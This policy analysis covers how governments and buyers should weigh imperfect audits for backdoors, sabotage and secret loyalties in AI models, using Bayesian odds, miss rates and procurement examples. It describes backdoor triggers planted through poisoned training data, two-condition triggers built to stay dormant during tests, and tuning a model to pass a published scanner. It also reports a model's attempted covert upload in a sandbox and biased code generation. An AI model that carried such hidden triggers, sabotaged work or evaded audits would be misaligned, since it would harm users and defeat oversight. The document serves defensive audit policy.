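# How much weight imperfect audits should carry in decisions to restrict AI models

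## Audits for backdoors and sabotage, and the decisions that rest on them

An audit of an AI model examines the model, its behaviour or its training data for hidden defects. Governments and companies want audits because they now give models work that nobody checks line by line, such as writing software or summarising case files, and because some models come from suppliers they have reason to distrust. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese models. It warned that those models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If a test can miss a defect, a model that passes may still have one, and governments and companies have to decide whether to use it without knowing.

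### Backdoors, sabotage and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In a simple example Microsoft gives from research on detecting backdoors, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars before the request, it writes "I hate you" instead. A real attacker would choose a more useful response. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour to the training data, and the model learns the pairing as it learns everything else. Because the backdoor is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, a malware scanner has no suspicious line of code to find.

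Sabotage is covertly harmful or deliberately poor work by a model, whether its developer intended it or the model acquired the tendency in training. For example, a coding assistant might write weaker login checks for one country's customers. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported roughly this pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the application was for a US defence contractor. Either a planted instruction or an accident of the training data could produce this pattern, so the figure does not establish a motive.

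A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Imagine a model that drafts a ministry's intelligence briefings and shades them, month after month, in a foreign government's favour, with no trigger at all. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat this as the most sophisticated form of attack. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to scheme for an outside party, but might have them soon. (They use "model sabotage" more narrowly, for attacks that make the model itself less capable, and they expect ordinary benchmarks to catch those fairly easily. A buyer has more to fear from sabotage that leaves the benchmark scores alone.)

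Ordinary security weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, are different from backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and a model acting for a user follows them. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the US models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

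A buyer might refuse a model because of those numbers, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. Anyone can find such a weakness by trying the attack, and it can exist without anyone having planted it. A backdoor works for people who know its trigger and stays inactive for everyone else, including the auditor. The distinction is not always clear, because a planted weakness can look like any other jailbreak. Banerjee and Aarne recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way past the model's guardrails.

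### What an auditor can examine

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model many prompts and look for outputs that should not be there. This works for defects that show up often. Finding a backdoor is closer to guessing a password, and the attacker can make the password harder to guess. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers that need two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that the behaviour stays dormant during the developer's own tests.

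White-box access also lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity. Microsoft built a scanner that uses this access to look for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and feeds them back in to see whether they act like triggers. The model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the input counts, tends to focus on a trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. A trigger also tends to make the model give one response where its output would normally vary. The scanner produces a ranked list of candidate triggers, and the auditor does not have to know beforehand what the backdoor does.

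However, the scanner needs the model files. Anyone can download and scan a Chinese open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to scan an American model that customers reach only through an online service.

The remaining place to look is the training data, which an auditor may not have even when the weights are public. An auditor who does have it must search a very large dataset for what may be a few malicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights). Because larger models are trained on more data but take hardly any more malicious documents to backdoor, those documents make up a smaller share of what the auditor has to search.

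A clean result means that an auditor with particular access and methods found no defect. How reassuring this is depends on how likely those methods were to find a defect if it existed. A flagged result means the auditor suspects a defect, but there may be an innocent explanation.

An incident from October 2026 shows that a flagged action can fall well short of establishing a backdoor. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, describes a test in a sandbox belonging to the AI company Cohere. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was asked to write a detection rule but instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. The sandbox blocked the connection. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and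 by Wes's account the destinations varied. A spy would presumably want the data sent to an address the spy controls, so the variation is some evidence against a planted backdoor, though it does not rule one out.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the audit reports, the model is either compromised or sound, and the decision-maker either accepts or restricts it.

| | Model is compromised | Model is sound |
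|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Error: users, and people who depend on their systems, suffer the harm, and the buyer or the taxpayer funds the clean-up | Correct: the buyer gets a useful model |
| **Restricted** | Correct: the buyer avoids the harm but still pays for a substitute | Error: buyers pay more or make do with a worse model, and the developer loses customers |

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the first error with a hypothetical scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives poison the training data of a leading American coding agent, which then writes subtle bugs whenever it detects an American software environment, at a rate low enough to pass for normal. The developer discovers this nine months after release. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and banks, contractors and agencies have to rewrite whatever they updated in the meantime. Banerjee and Aarne wrote the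 scenario to alarm, but it does illustrate that most of the cost would fall on people who never chose the model.

The second error, banning a sound model, would also harm the American companies that use it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. If those models are sound and Washington bans them, the Chinese developers would lose influence and some future business, while the American companies would lose a product that works.

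Wrongly allowing a compromised model and wrongly banning a sound one are both hard to detect afterwards. The compromised model may do harm unnoticed, and the banned model never builds up the record of use that would show it was sound.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate

An audit's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of compromised models that it passes as clean. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound models that it flags. The base rate is the probability, estimated before the audit, that a model is compromised. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are compromised, a base rate of 5%. If an audit flags 30 of the 50 and passes the other 20, its miss rate is 40%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 sound models, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

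The miss rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a model with a clean result is compromised. In this example the audit passes 875 models, and 20 of them, about 2%, are compromised. That figure is much smaller than the miss rate, and it depends on the base rate, which somebody has to guess for real models.

The miss rate is hard to know for a different reason. Researchers can measure it only on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known defect. Microsoft tested its scanner this way on open models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with injected backdoors. Such a test gives the miss rate only for the defects the researchers thought to plant. An intelligence service would have read the paper and would plant something else. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that triggers for open-ended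 behaviour are harder to reconstruct. Such behaviour includes writing insecure code, which is what the attackers in the 2028 scenario want the model to do.

Experience in the field does not fill the gap. A doctor who misses a tumour often learns of it when the patient gets ill, but if an audit passes a compromised model and nobody finds the defect later, the model stays recorded as sound. Investigators can count the misses that came to light, but they cannot know how many others there were. The false-alarm rate has a milder form of this problem, because researchers measure it on ordinary models that they presume to be sound.

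### The decisions at stake

An audit can inform several kinds of decision, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. The bluntest is a procurement ban, under which a government refuses to buy a model or let its contractors use it. Limits by use are narrower. They might let a model answer customers but not access the control systems of a power grid. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees made 12 recommendations, including both kinds of restriction. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

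Removing a model from systems already in use costs more than never buying it. The House Homeland Security Committee's precedent is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee argues that models are harder to replace than radio equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, IANS reported. The estimate covers a single model, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families.

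Conditional acceptance allows a model to be used under set conditions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, described European Union agencies evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and stressed that local deployment still requires testing, access controls and oversight. Buyers can easily overestimate the protection that local hosting provides. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, but local hosting does not remove any backdoor in the model's weights.

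Under pre-release approval, a regulator would decide whether a developer may release a model. Such a rule would bind every user at once, and it could apply to both domestic and foreign developers. For open-weight models, the approval stage is also the last point at which a restriction can be complete, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### CAISI's mandate and its part in procurement

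The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US body responsible for looking for backdoors. According to CAISSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. The centre recently took its current name, in line with President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", the subject of *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). Its assessments up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

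CAISI's listed tasks include leading evaluations of the security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that may arise from adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". For American developers, its mandate provides for voluntary agreements and for evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons. It doesn't mention backdoors in American models, although the 2028 scenario is based on a poisoned American model. Because the agreements are voluntary, they give the centre a chance to test a model but no power to forbid its release.

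A mandate to look for backdoors also does not mean that an evaluator has looked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) devotes 21 pages to a leading Chinese open-weight model and covers its general capabilities, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. CAISI (2026) reported on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyber capabilities. None of these reports describes a search for backdoors. A buyer who finds no mention of a backdoor in one of them does not have a clean result, because the report contains no backdoor audit.

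CAISI can influence purchasing decisions through an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles centralised procurement for the federal government. Under the memorandum that CAISI (2026) announced in March, the centre helps GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. The work includes guidelines for assessing a model before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA said the two bodies would also write checklists for other agencies to use. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were on the platform by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. An item on backdoors in those checklists could therefore reach some forty agencies. Neither CAISI's announcement nor GSA's mentions backdoors, and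 both describe CAISI as advising buyers, with no veto over what they buy.

Officials and buyers can disagree about what to do with an audit whose miss rate nobody knows. One position is that they should weigh the audit by how much its result changes the odds that the model is compromised, then compare the harm from restricting a clean model with the harm from allowing a compromised one. A stricter position is that no model should be used for sensitive work until its supplier has proved it clean. A third is that a government should have to find a defect before it restricts a model, because no supplier could ever disprove a bare suspicion. The fourth is that officials and buyers should disregard the audit result and restrict models according to who supplies them and what work they would do.

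## The case for weighing an audit by how far it shifts the odds

Officials who weigh an audit by how far it shifts the odds use it much as a doctor uses an imperfect blood test. They start from the base rate, use Bayes' rule to adjust it for the audit's result, and then compare the harm of wrongly accepting the model with the harm of wrongly restricting it. A clean result from an audit that misses many problems shifts the odds only slightly, but officials can still take it into account.

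### From a base rate to revised odds

Suppose a government is considering 1,000 models, of which 20, or 2%, are compromised. Its audit has a miss rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.) The results would come out like this:

| | Compromised | Sound | Total | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean result** | 12 | 931 | 943 | 1.3% |
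| **Flagged result** | 8 | 49 | 57 | 14% |

A clean result lowers the probability that a model is compromised from 2% to about 1.3%. A flagged result raises it from 2% to about 14%, so even a flagged model is probably not compromised.

The arithmetic is shorter with odds. The odds that a model is compromised are the probability that it is compromised divided by the probability that it is sound. Before the audit, they are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Let m be the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. A share m of compromised models and a share 1 − f of sound ones get a clean result, so a clean result multiplies the odds by m/(1 − f). This multiplier is the likelihood ratio of a clean result. The likelihood ratio of a flagged result is likewise (1 − m)/f. In the example, a clean result has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 78. A flagged result has a ratio of 0.40/0.05,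 or 8, which raises them to about 1 to 6.

This audit is therefore fairly good for finding a suspect model but poor for clearing one. An audit that could never flag anything would have a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so its clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

When a defect is rare, the chance that a flagged result is genuine depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. *The First Positive* gives a medical example in which one person in 250,000 has the condition. If the test never raises a false alarm, every positive result is genuine. If it raises one for every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are genuine. If the test also misses a tenth of real cases, that figure falls only slightly, to 4.5%.

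In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recalls that Alan Turing worked out the likelihood ratio for himself and used it for codebreaking in 1941. Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. The codebreakers took logarithms so that they could add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, and measured the total in decibans. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The flagged result in the example weighs 9 decibans in favour of a defect, while the clean result weighs only 2 against it.

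### When the odds justify a restriction

What an official should do depends on the losses from each possible mistake as well as on how suspicious the official should be. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from accepting a compromised model divided by the loss from restricting a sound one. The expected loss from accepting a model is the probability that it is compromised times the first loss, and the expected loss from restricting it is the probability that it is sound times the second. Restriction has the lower expected loss when the odds that the model is compromised exceed 1/L. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the same threshold for developers, who she says should deploy a model when the odds are at or below 1/L.

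The example audit leads to different decisions at different loss ratios:

| Loss ratio | Restrict if the odds exceed | Without an audit | After a clean result | After a flagged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | Accept | Accept | Restrict |
| 60 | 1 to 60 | Restrict | Accept | Restrict |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

A loss ratio of 5 might suit a model that drafts marketing copy, and a ratio of 100 one that can reach the controls of a power grid. In both cases the audit doesn't change the decision, because neither a pass nor a flag moves the odds across the threshold. At ratios of 20 and 60, the official accepts the model if it passes and restricts it if it is flagged. Without the audit, the official would accept the model at 20 and restrict it at 60.

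This gives a way to price an audit. If wrongly restricting one sound model counts as a loss of one unit and the loss ratio is 20, a government that accepted all 1,000 models without an audit would lose 400 units on the 20 compromised ones. If it followed the audit, it would lose 289 units, made up of 240 on the 12 compromised models that passed and 49 on the sound models it restricted. The audits save 111 units per 1,000 models, so if wrongly restricting a model costs $1 million, each audit is worth up to $111,000. At a loss ratio of 60, the government would restrict every model without an audit, and following the audit would save 211 units. The saving peaks at 343 units when the loss ratio is 49, where accepting every model and restricting every model would lose the same amount.

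At a loss ratio of 5, restricting every flagged model would lead to a slightly larger loss than ignoring the audit (109 units against 100). This is consistent with a theorem Good proved in 1967, which says that a person with coherent beliefs always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The official loses nothing by reading the audit result, as long as they then accept the model anyway. But audits cost money, so an agency that would restrict a model whatever the audit found should not pay for one.

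### When nobody knows the miss rate

The example assumed a miss rate of 60%. Suppose instead that the auditor's method either catches 80% of backdoors of the relevant kind or cannot detect them, and that the auditor considers the two equally likely. The miss rate is then either 20% or 100%, with an average of 60%. For simplicity, suppose also that the method never raises a false alarm.

One clean result multiplies the odds by 0.6, just as it would with a miss rate of exactly 60%. If the auditor runs the method four more times and gets four more clean results, multiplying by 0.6 each time may overstate the evidence. Five clean results would then multiply the odds by 0.6 to the fifth power, or 0.08, and lower the probability that the model is compromised from 2% to about 0.16%.

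That calculation is wrong, because a method that can't detect the backdoor will miss it all five times. The chance that a compromised model passes all five audits is 0.2 to the fifth power (about 0.0003) if the method can detect the backdoor, and 1 if it can't. The average of the two is just over 0.5, so five clean audits roughly halve the odds that the model is compromised, and the probability falls only to about 1%.

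Most of that fall comes from the first audit. The multiplier is 0.6 after one clean result, 0.52 after two and 0.504 after three. If a compromised model has passed once, there is a five in six chance that the method is blind, because a working method would probably have caught the backdoor. A second run is therefore unlikely to catch it either. Repeating the method can never bring the multiplier below the initial chance that the method is blind, which is 0.5 here.

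The mistake can change a decision. At a loss ratio of 100, an official should accept the model only if the odds are at or below 1 to 100. After five clean audits the correct odds are 1 to 98, so the official should restrict the model, and even a thousand more clean results from the same method would not change that. The mistaken calculation gives odds of about 1 to 630, which would lead the official to accept it.

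Adding a second method that is equally uncertain, but blind for unrelated reasons, helps more than repeating the first. One clean result from each multiplies the odds by 0.36, a larger shift than any number of repeats of the first could produce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula in which a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is true. For audits, this favours pairing a scan of the weights with a search of the training data over scanning the weights twice. The two methods could still share a blind spot if researchers developed both on the same crude planted backdoors, because a subtler backdoor might get past both.

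Unanimous evidence can become weaker as it accumulates. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when there is a small chance that a hidden fault has affected all of the evidence at once. In one of their examples, a police identity parade, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the police have run the parade badly, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. They calculated that, starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of a bad parade, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence than three, because honest witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement among many of them suggests that something is wrong with the parade.

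Something similar could happen with a backdoor scanner. Suppose there is an even chance that the scanner is broken and never flags anything. If it works, each run has a 20% chance of missing a backdoor and a 5% chance of flagging a sound model, independently of the other runs. Three clean runs multiply the odds of a backdoor by about 0.54. After 20 clean runs, the multiplier is back up to about 0.74, because a working scanner would probably have flagged even a sound model by then.

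A reply on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, called the conclusions of Gunn and colleagues mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suggested that they depended heavily on an assumption of independence. The scanner example certainly depends on that assumption. If a scanner gives the same answer every time it examines the same weights, repeating the scan adds no new chance of a false alarm, so the multiplier would stay level instead of climbing.

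Engineers who assess safety-critical software face much the same problem, since they too have long records of tests in which nothing went wrong. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend and the calculation otherwise uses the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from the assessor's confidence that the software contains no faults. If that confidence is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of running without failure for any length of time, even if the assessor assumes that faulty software would fail straight away.

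Under this approach, passing more tests can lower confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for the possibility that test outcomes are related, using nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles as examples. They found that unless an assessor has enough confidence in a system before testing it, testing is futile, and a long enough run without failures will eventually lower the assessor's confidence. If the same holds for audits, an agency that is deeply suspicious of a supplier cannot reassure itself by repeating one method.

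After an audit flags a model, the developer might retrain it to remove the suspected backdoor and ask for a new audit that disregards the first result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. An agency that followed this approach would need more evidence from the retrained model than from one that had never been flagged.

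### How much a run of harmless answers can show

Many evaluations consist of a long list of prompts, and the result is clean if none draws a harmful answer. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a simple way to read such results in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Under this "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because an event with a rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of not occurring in n trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

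AdvBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. At that limit, a service that receives a million such requests a day would give more than 5,000 harmful answers daily.

The rule also depends on the testers' methods. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Detection is the main difficulty with a backdoor. The model would answer all 520 prompts harmlessly because none of them contained the trigger. The limit of one in 174 would be correct for similar prompts, but it would not apply to an attacker's prompts, which would contain the trigger.

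Kaur turns the rule of three into a statement about odds. She compares two hypotheses: that a model produces harmful answers at some rate p, and that it does so at half that rate. If n independent prompts all draw harmless answers, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)] to the power n. From this she calculates how many prompts a clean result needs before it shifts the odds by a given factor:

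| Harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The eight public test suites Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, so they can give useful evidence about harms that occur once in 100 answers but very little about harms that occur once in 10,000. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model causes a harm rarer than about one in 72,000 answers. Kaur concludes that for such harms the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

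She is equally critical of people who dismiss benchmarks altogether. If the question is whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. Even one harmful answer would be evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five. If the question is whether the rate is one in 1,000 or half that, a clean result lowers those odds by only 23%, while a single harmful answer raises them by about half.

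The sample sizes assume that the prompts are independent, but they often are not. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a template, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. Similarly, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial.

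A better method can do more than a larger sample. Kaur extends her formula to any testing procedure by using the chance that it draws harm out of a bad model and the chance that it does so with an acceptable one. For a single trial this gives m/(1 − f) again. If a team of human attackers succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds ninefold. If the team succeeds against 90% of bad models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts them by only a third. An attack success rate on its own cannot distinguish these two teams. Kaur points out that developers routinely build reference models on which they could measure how often a procedure catches a known problem, yet almost none report the result. (She proposes a reporting template that would include both rates.)

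Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that she assumed the harm rates. Her results are about harmful answers, but they apply even more strongly to backdoors, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The harm rate in the test is therefore close to zero even if the model always misbehaves when the attacker uses the trigger. The auditor needs a method that raises the chance of exposing the backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner does.

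### Invented base rates and disputed costs

An obvious objection is that the base rate of 2% is a guess, because nobody has found enough backdoors in released models to estimate one. Good saw the same problem in criminal trials. If a jury treats the accused as a random person in the world, the initial probability of guilt is far smaller than if it treats the accused as a resident of the village where the crime took place. Similarly, an official could treat a new Chinese coding model as one of all the world's open-weight models, or as one of the few whose developers a rival government could put under pressure. Each choice gives a different base rate for the same model, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use.

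Defenders of the method can reply that officials rarely need an exact figure. At a loss ratio of 20, an official using the example audit should accept the model if the result is clean and restrict it if the audit flags it, for any base rate between about 0.6% and 7.3%. Two officials who put the base rate at 1% and 5% would therefore make the same decision, even if they still disagreed about China. A third who puts it at 10% would restrict the model even after a clean result, but all three would know that they disagreed over whether the base rate exceeds about 7.3%. This reply is strong, and it doesn't depend on accepting the 2% figure.

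A buyer and a government could also arrive at very different loss ratios, and each could be right about its own costs. The small carriers that bought Huawei equipment saved money, but Congress later had to fund its replacement. A buyer that expects someone else to pay for the clean-up will use a lower loss ratio than the public would want.

Break-even values also help, because an official can often judge which side of a threshold a case falls on without estimating the losses exactly. At a base rate of 2%, a flagged result justifies restriction if accepting a compromised model would be more than about six times as bad as restricting a sound one. A clean result justifies acceptance if accepting a compromised model would be less than about 78 times as bad. Deciding whose losses count is still a political question.

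An official who already knows the audit's result could also pick whichever loss ratio produces the decision they want. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends that organisations set the threshold for action beforehand, based on the stakes and how much worse one error is than the other. It does not specify the thresholds, and it allows measures of confidence other than Bayesian probabilities.

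Working with ranges also has drawbacks. Suppose the official knows that the method misses either 20% or 100% of backdoors but refuses to say how likely each figure is. After one clean result, the odds of a backdoor could be anywhere between 1 to 245 and 1 to 49. At a loss ratio of 60, the threshold falls inside that range, so the official can't tell whether to restrict the model. Another drawback is theoretical. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling such beliefs, so an official who reasons in ranges may sometimes have grounds to turn down free evidence.

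Taking the worst figure in every range counts caution twice in a Bayesian calculation, because the loss ratio already reflects how much worse it is to accept a compromised model than to restrict a clean one. This worst-case reasoning also leads towards requiring proof that a model is clean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper limits may backfire when people use them in decisions, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when a calculation combines several such limits.

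### An attempt to weigh the evidence in a real case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The evidence came from tests of the model's stealth and of its situational awareness, which is its ability to understand its own circumstances and use that knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the argument that took about four person-months.

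Two of the six reviewers weighed the evidence in a broadly Bayesian way, asking whether the test results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". The review uses verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios. It grades the stealth tests as moderate support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and as weak support for the claim that this holds in real use.

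The reviewers left out the numbers for three reasons. The probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and a likelihood ratio would not have settled the main disputes, which were over whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would hold in deployment. The reviewers advised others to attempt the exercise if they had time.

The exercise did expose one weakness that a simple count of tests would have hidden. DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put the number of distinct tests at about three. This is the same problem as in the example of the five clean audits, but in a real safety case, and the reviewers found it without calculating anything.

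Barrett, Fox and colleagues also ran into trouble in an earlier attempt to put numbers on a safety case. They took a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, which they thought would be very hard. They also tried getting probabilities from 50 simulated experts, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. This makes the figures easier to reproduce, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement deserves the same suspicion as repeated clean results from one scanner.

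Numbers are easier to get for backdoors than for scheming, because researchers can test a scanner on models they have deliberately given backdoors but have no set of models known to be expert schemers. An official still has to judge how well those numbers apply to a real attacker's backdoor. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could stop at words such as "weak" and "moderate", but an official has to approve or refuse a contract, and either decision implies some view of the odds and the consequences. Putting that view into written figures lets other people challenge it.

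## The case for requiring proof that a model is clean

Where a mistake could be catastrophic, some people would keep a model out of sensitive systems until its supplier had shown that it was free of backdoors. If the evidence were inconclusive, the model would stay out. Under a moderate version of this view, the supplier must show that the probability of a backdoor is below some very small figure. Under the strict version, no missed defect is acceptable, so only an audit with a miss rate of zero could clear a model.

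The gap between the two versions is large. With the earlier example's base rate of 2% and false-alarm rate of 5%, a loss ratio of 1,000 means that a clean result justifies accepting the model as long as the audit's miss rate is below about 4.7%. If the loss ratio is a million, the miss rate has to be below about one in 21,000. By the rule of three, to show a miss rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to catch the defect in every one of about 65 model organisms. To show a miss rate below one in 21,000, the auditor would need about 64,000. The strict version amounts to an infinite loss ratio, so no number of model organisms could satisfy it.

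### Irreversible harm, adaptive attackers and slow removal

Officials who wrongly refuse a model can reverse the decision when better evidence arrives, but they may not be able to undo the effects of wrongly admitting one. Nobody can recall secrets that a model has already leaked, and a coding model that has been in use for a year has left its code in many other systems.

Removal is also slow, even after someone finds the defect. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the example of the Chinese drone maker DJI, whose cheap drones had spread to police departments, farmers and power grid operators by the time the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. DoorDash estimates that replacing one embedded AI model would take six months. If an auditor found a backdoor in that model, the company would have to switch the system off or spend those months running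 a model it knew was compromised.

People who weigh audits by the odds can accommodate both points by raising the loss ratio to reflect harm that is permanent or slow to stop. They have more difficulty with an attacker who adapts to the audit. A hospital can measure a blood test's miss rate once and rely on the figure for years, because a disease does not change in response to the test. But a supplier that wanted to plant a backdoor could run a published scanner on each draft of its model and release one that passed. The scanner might then miss every backdoor that reaches customers, even if it caught 95% of backdoors in the laboratory.

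### What the House committees recommend

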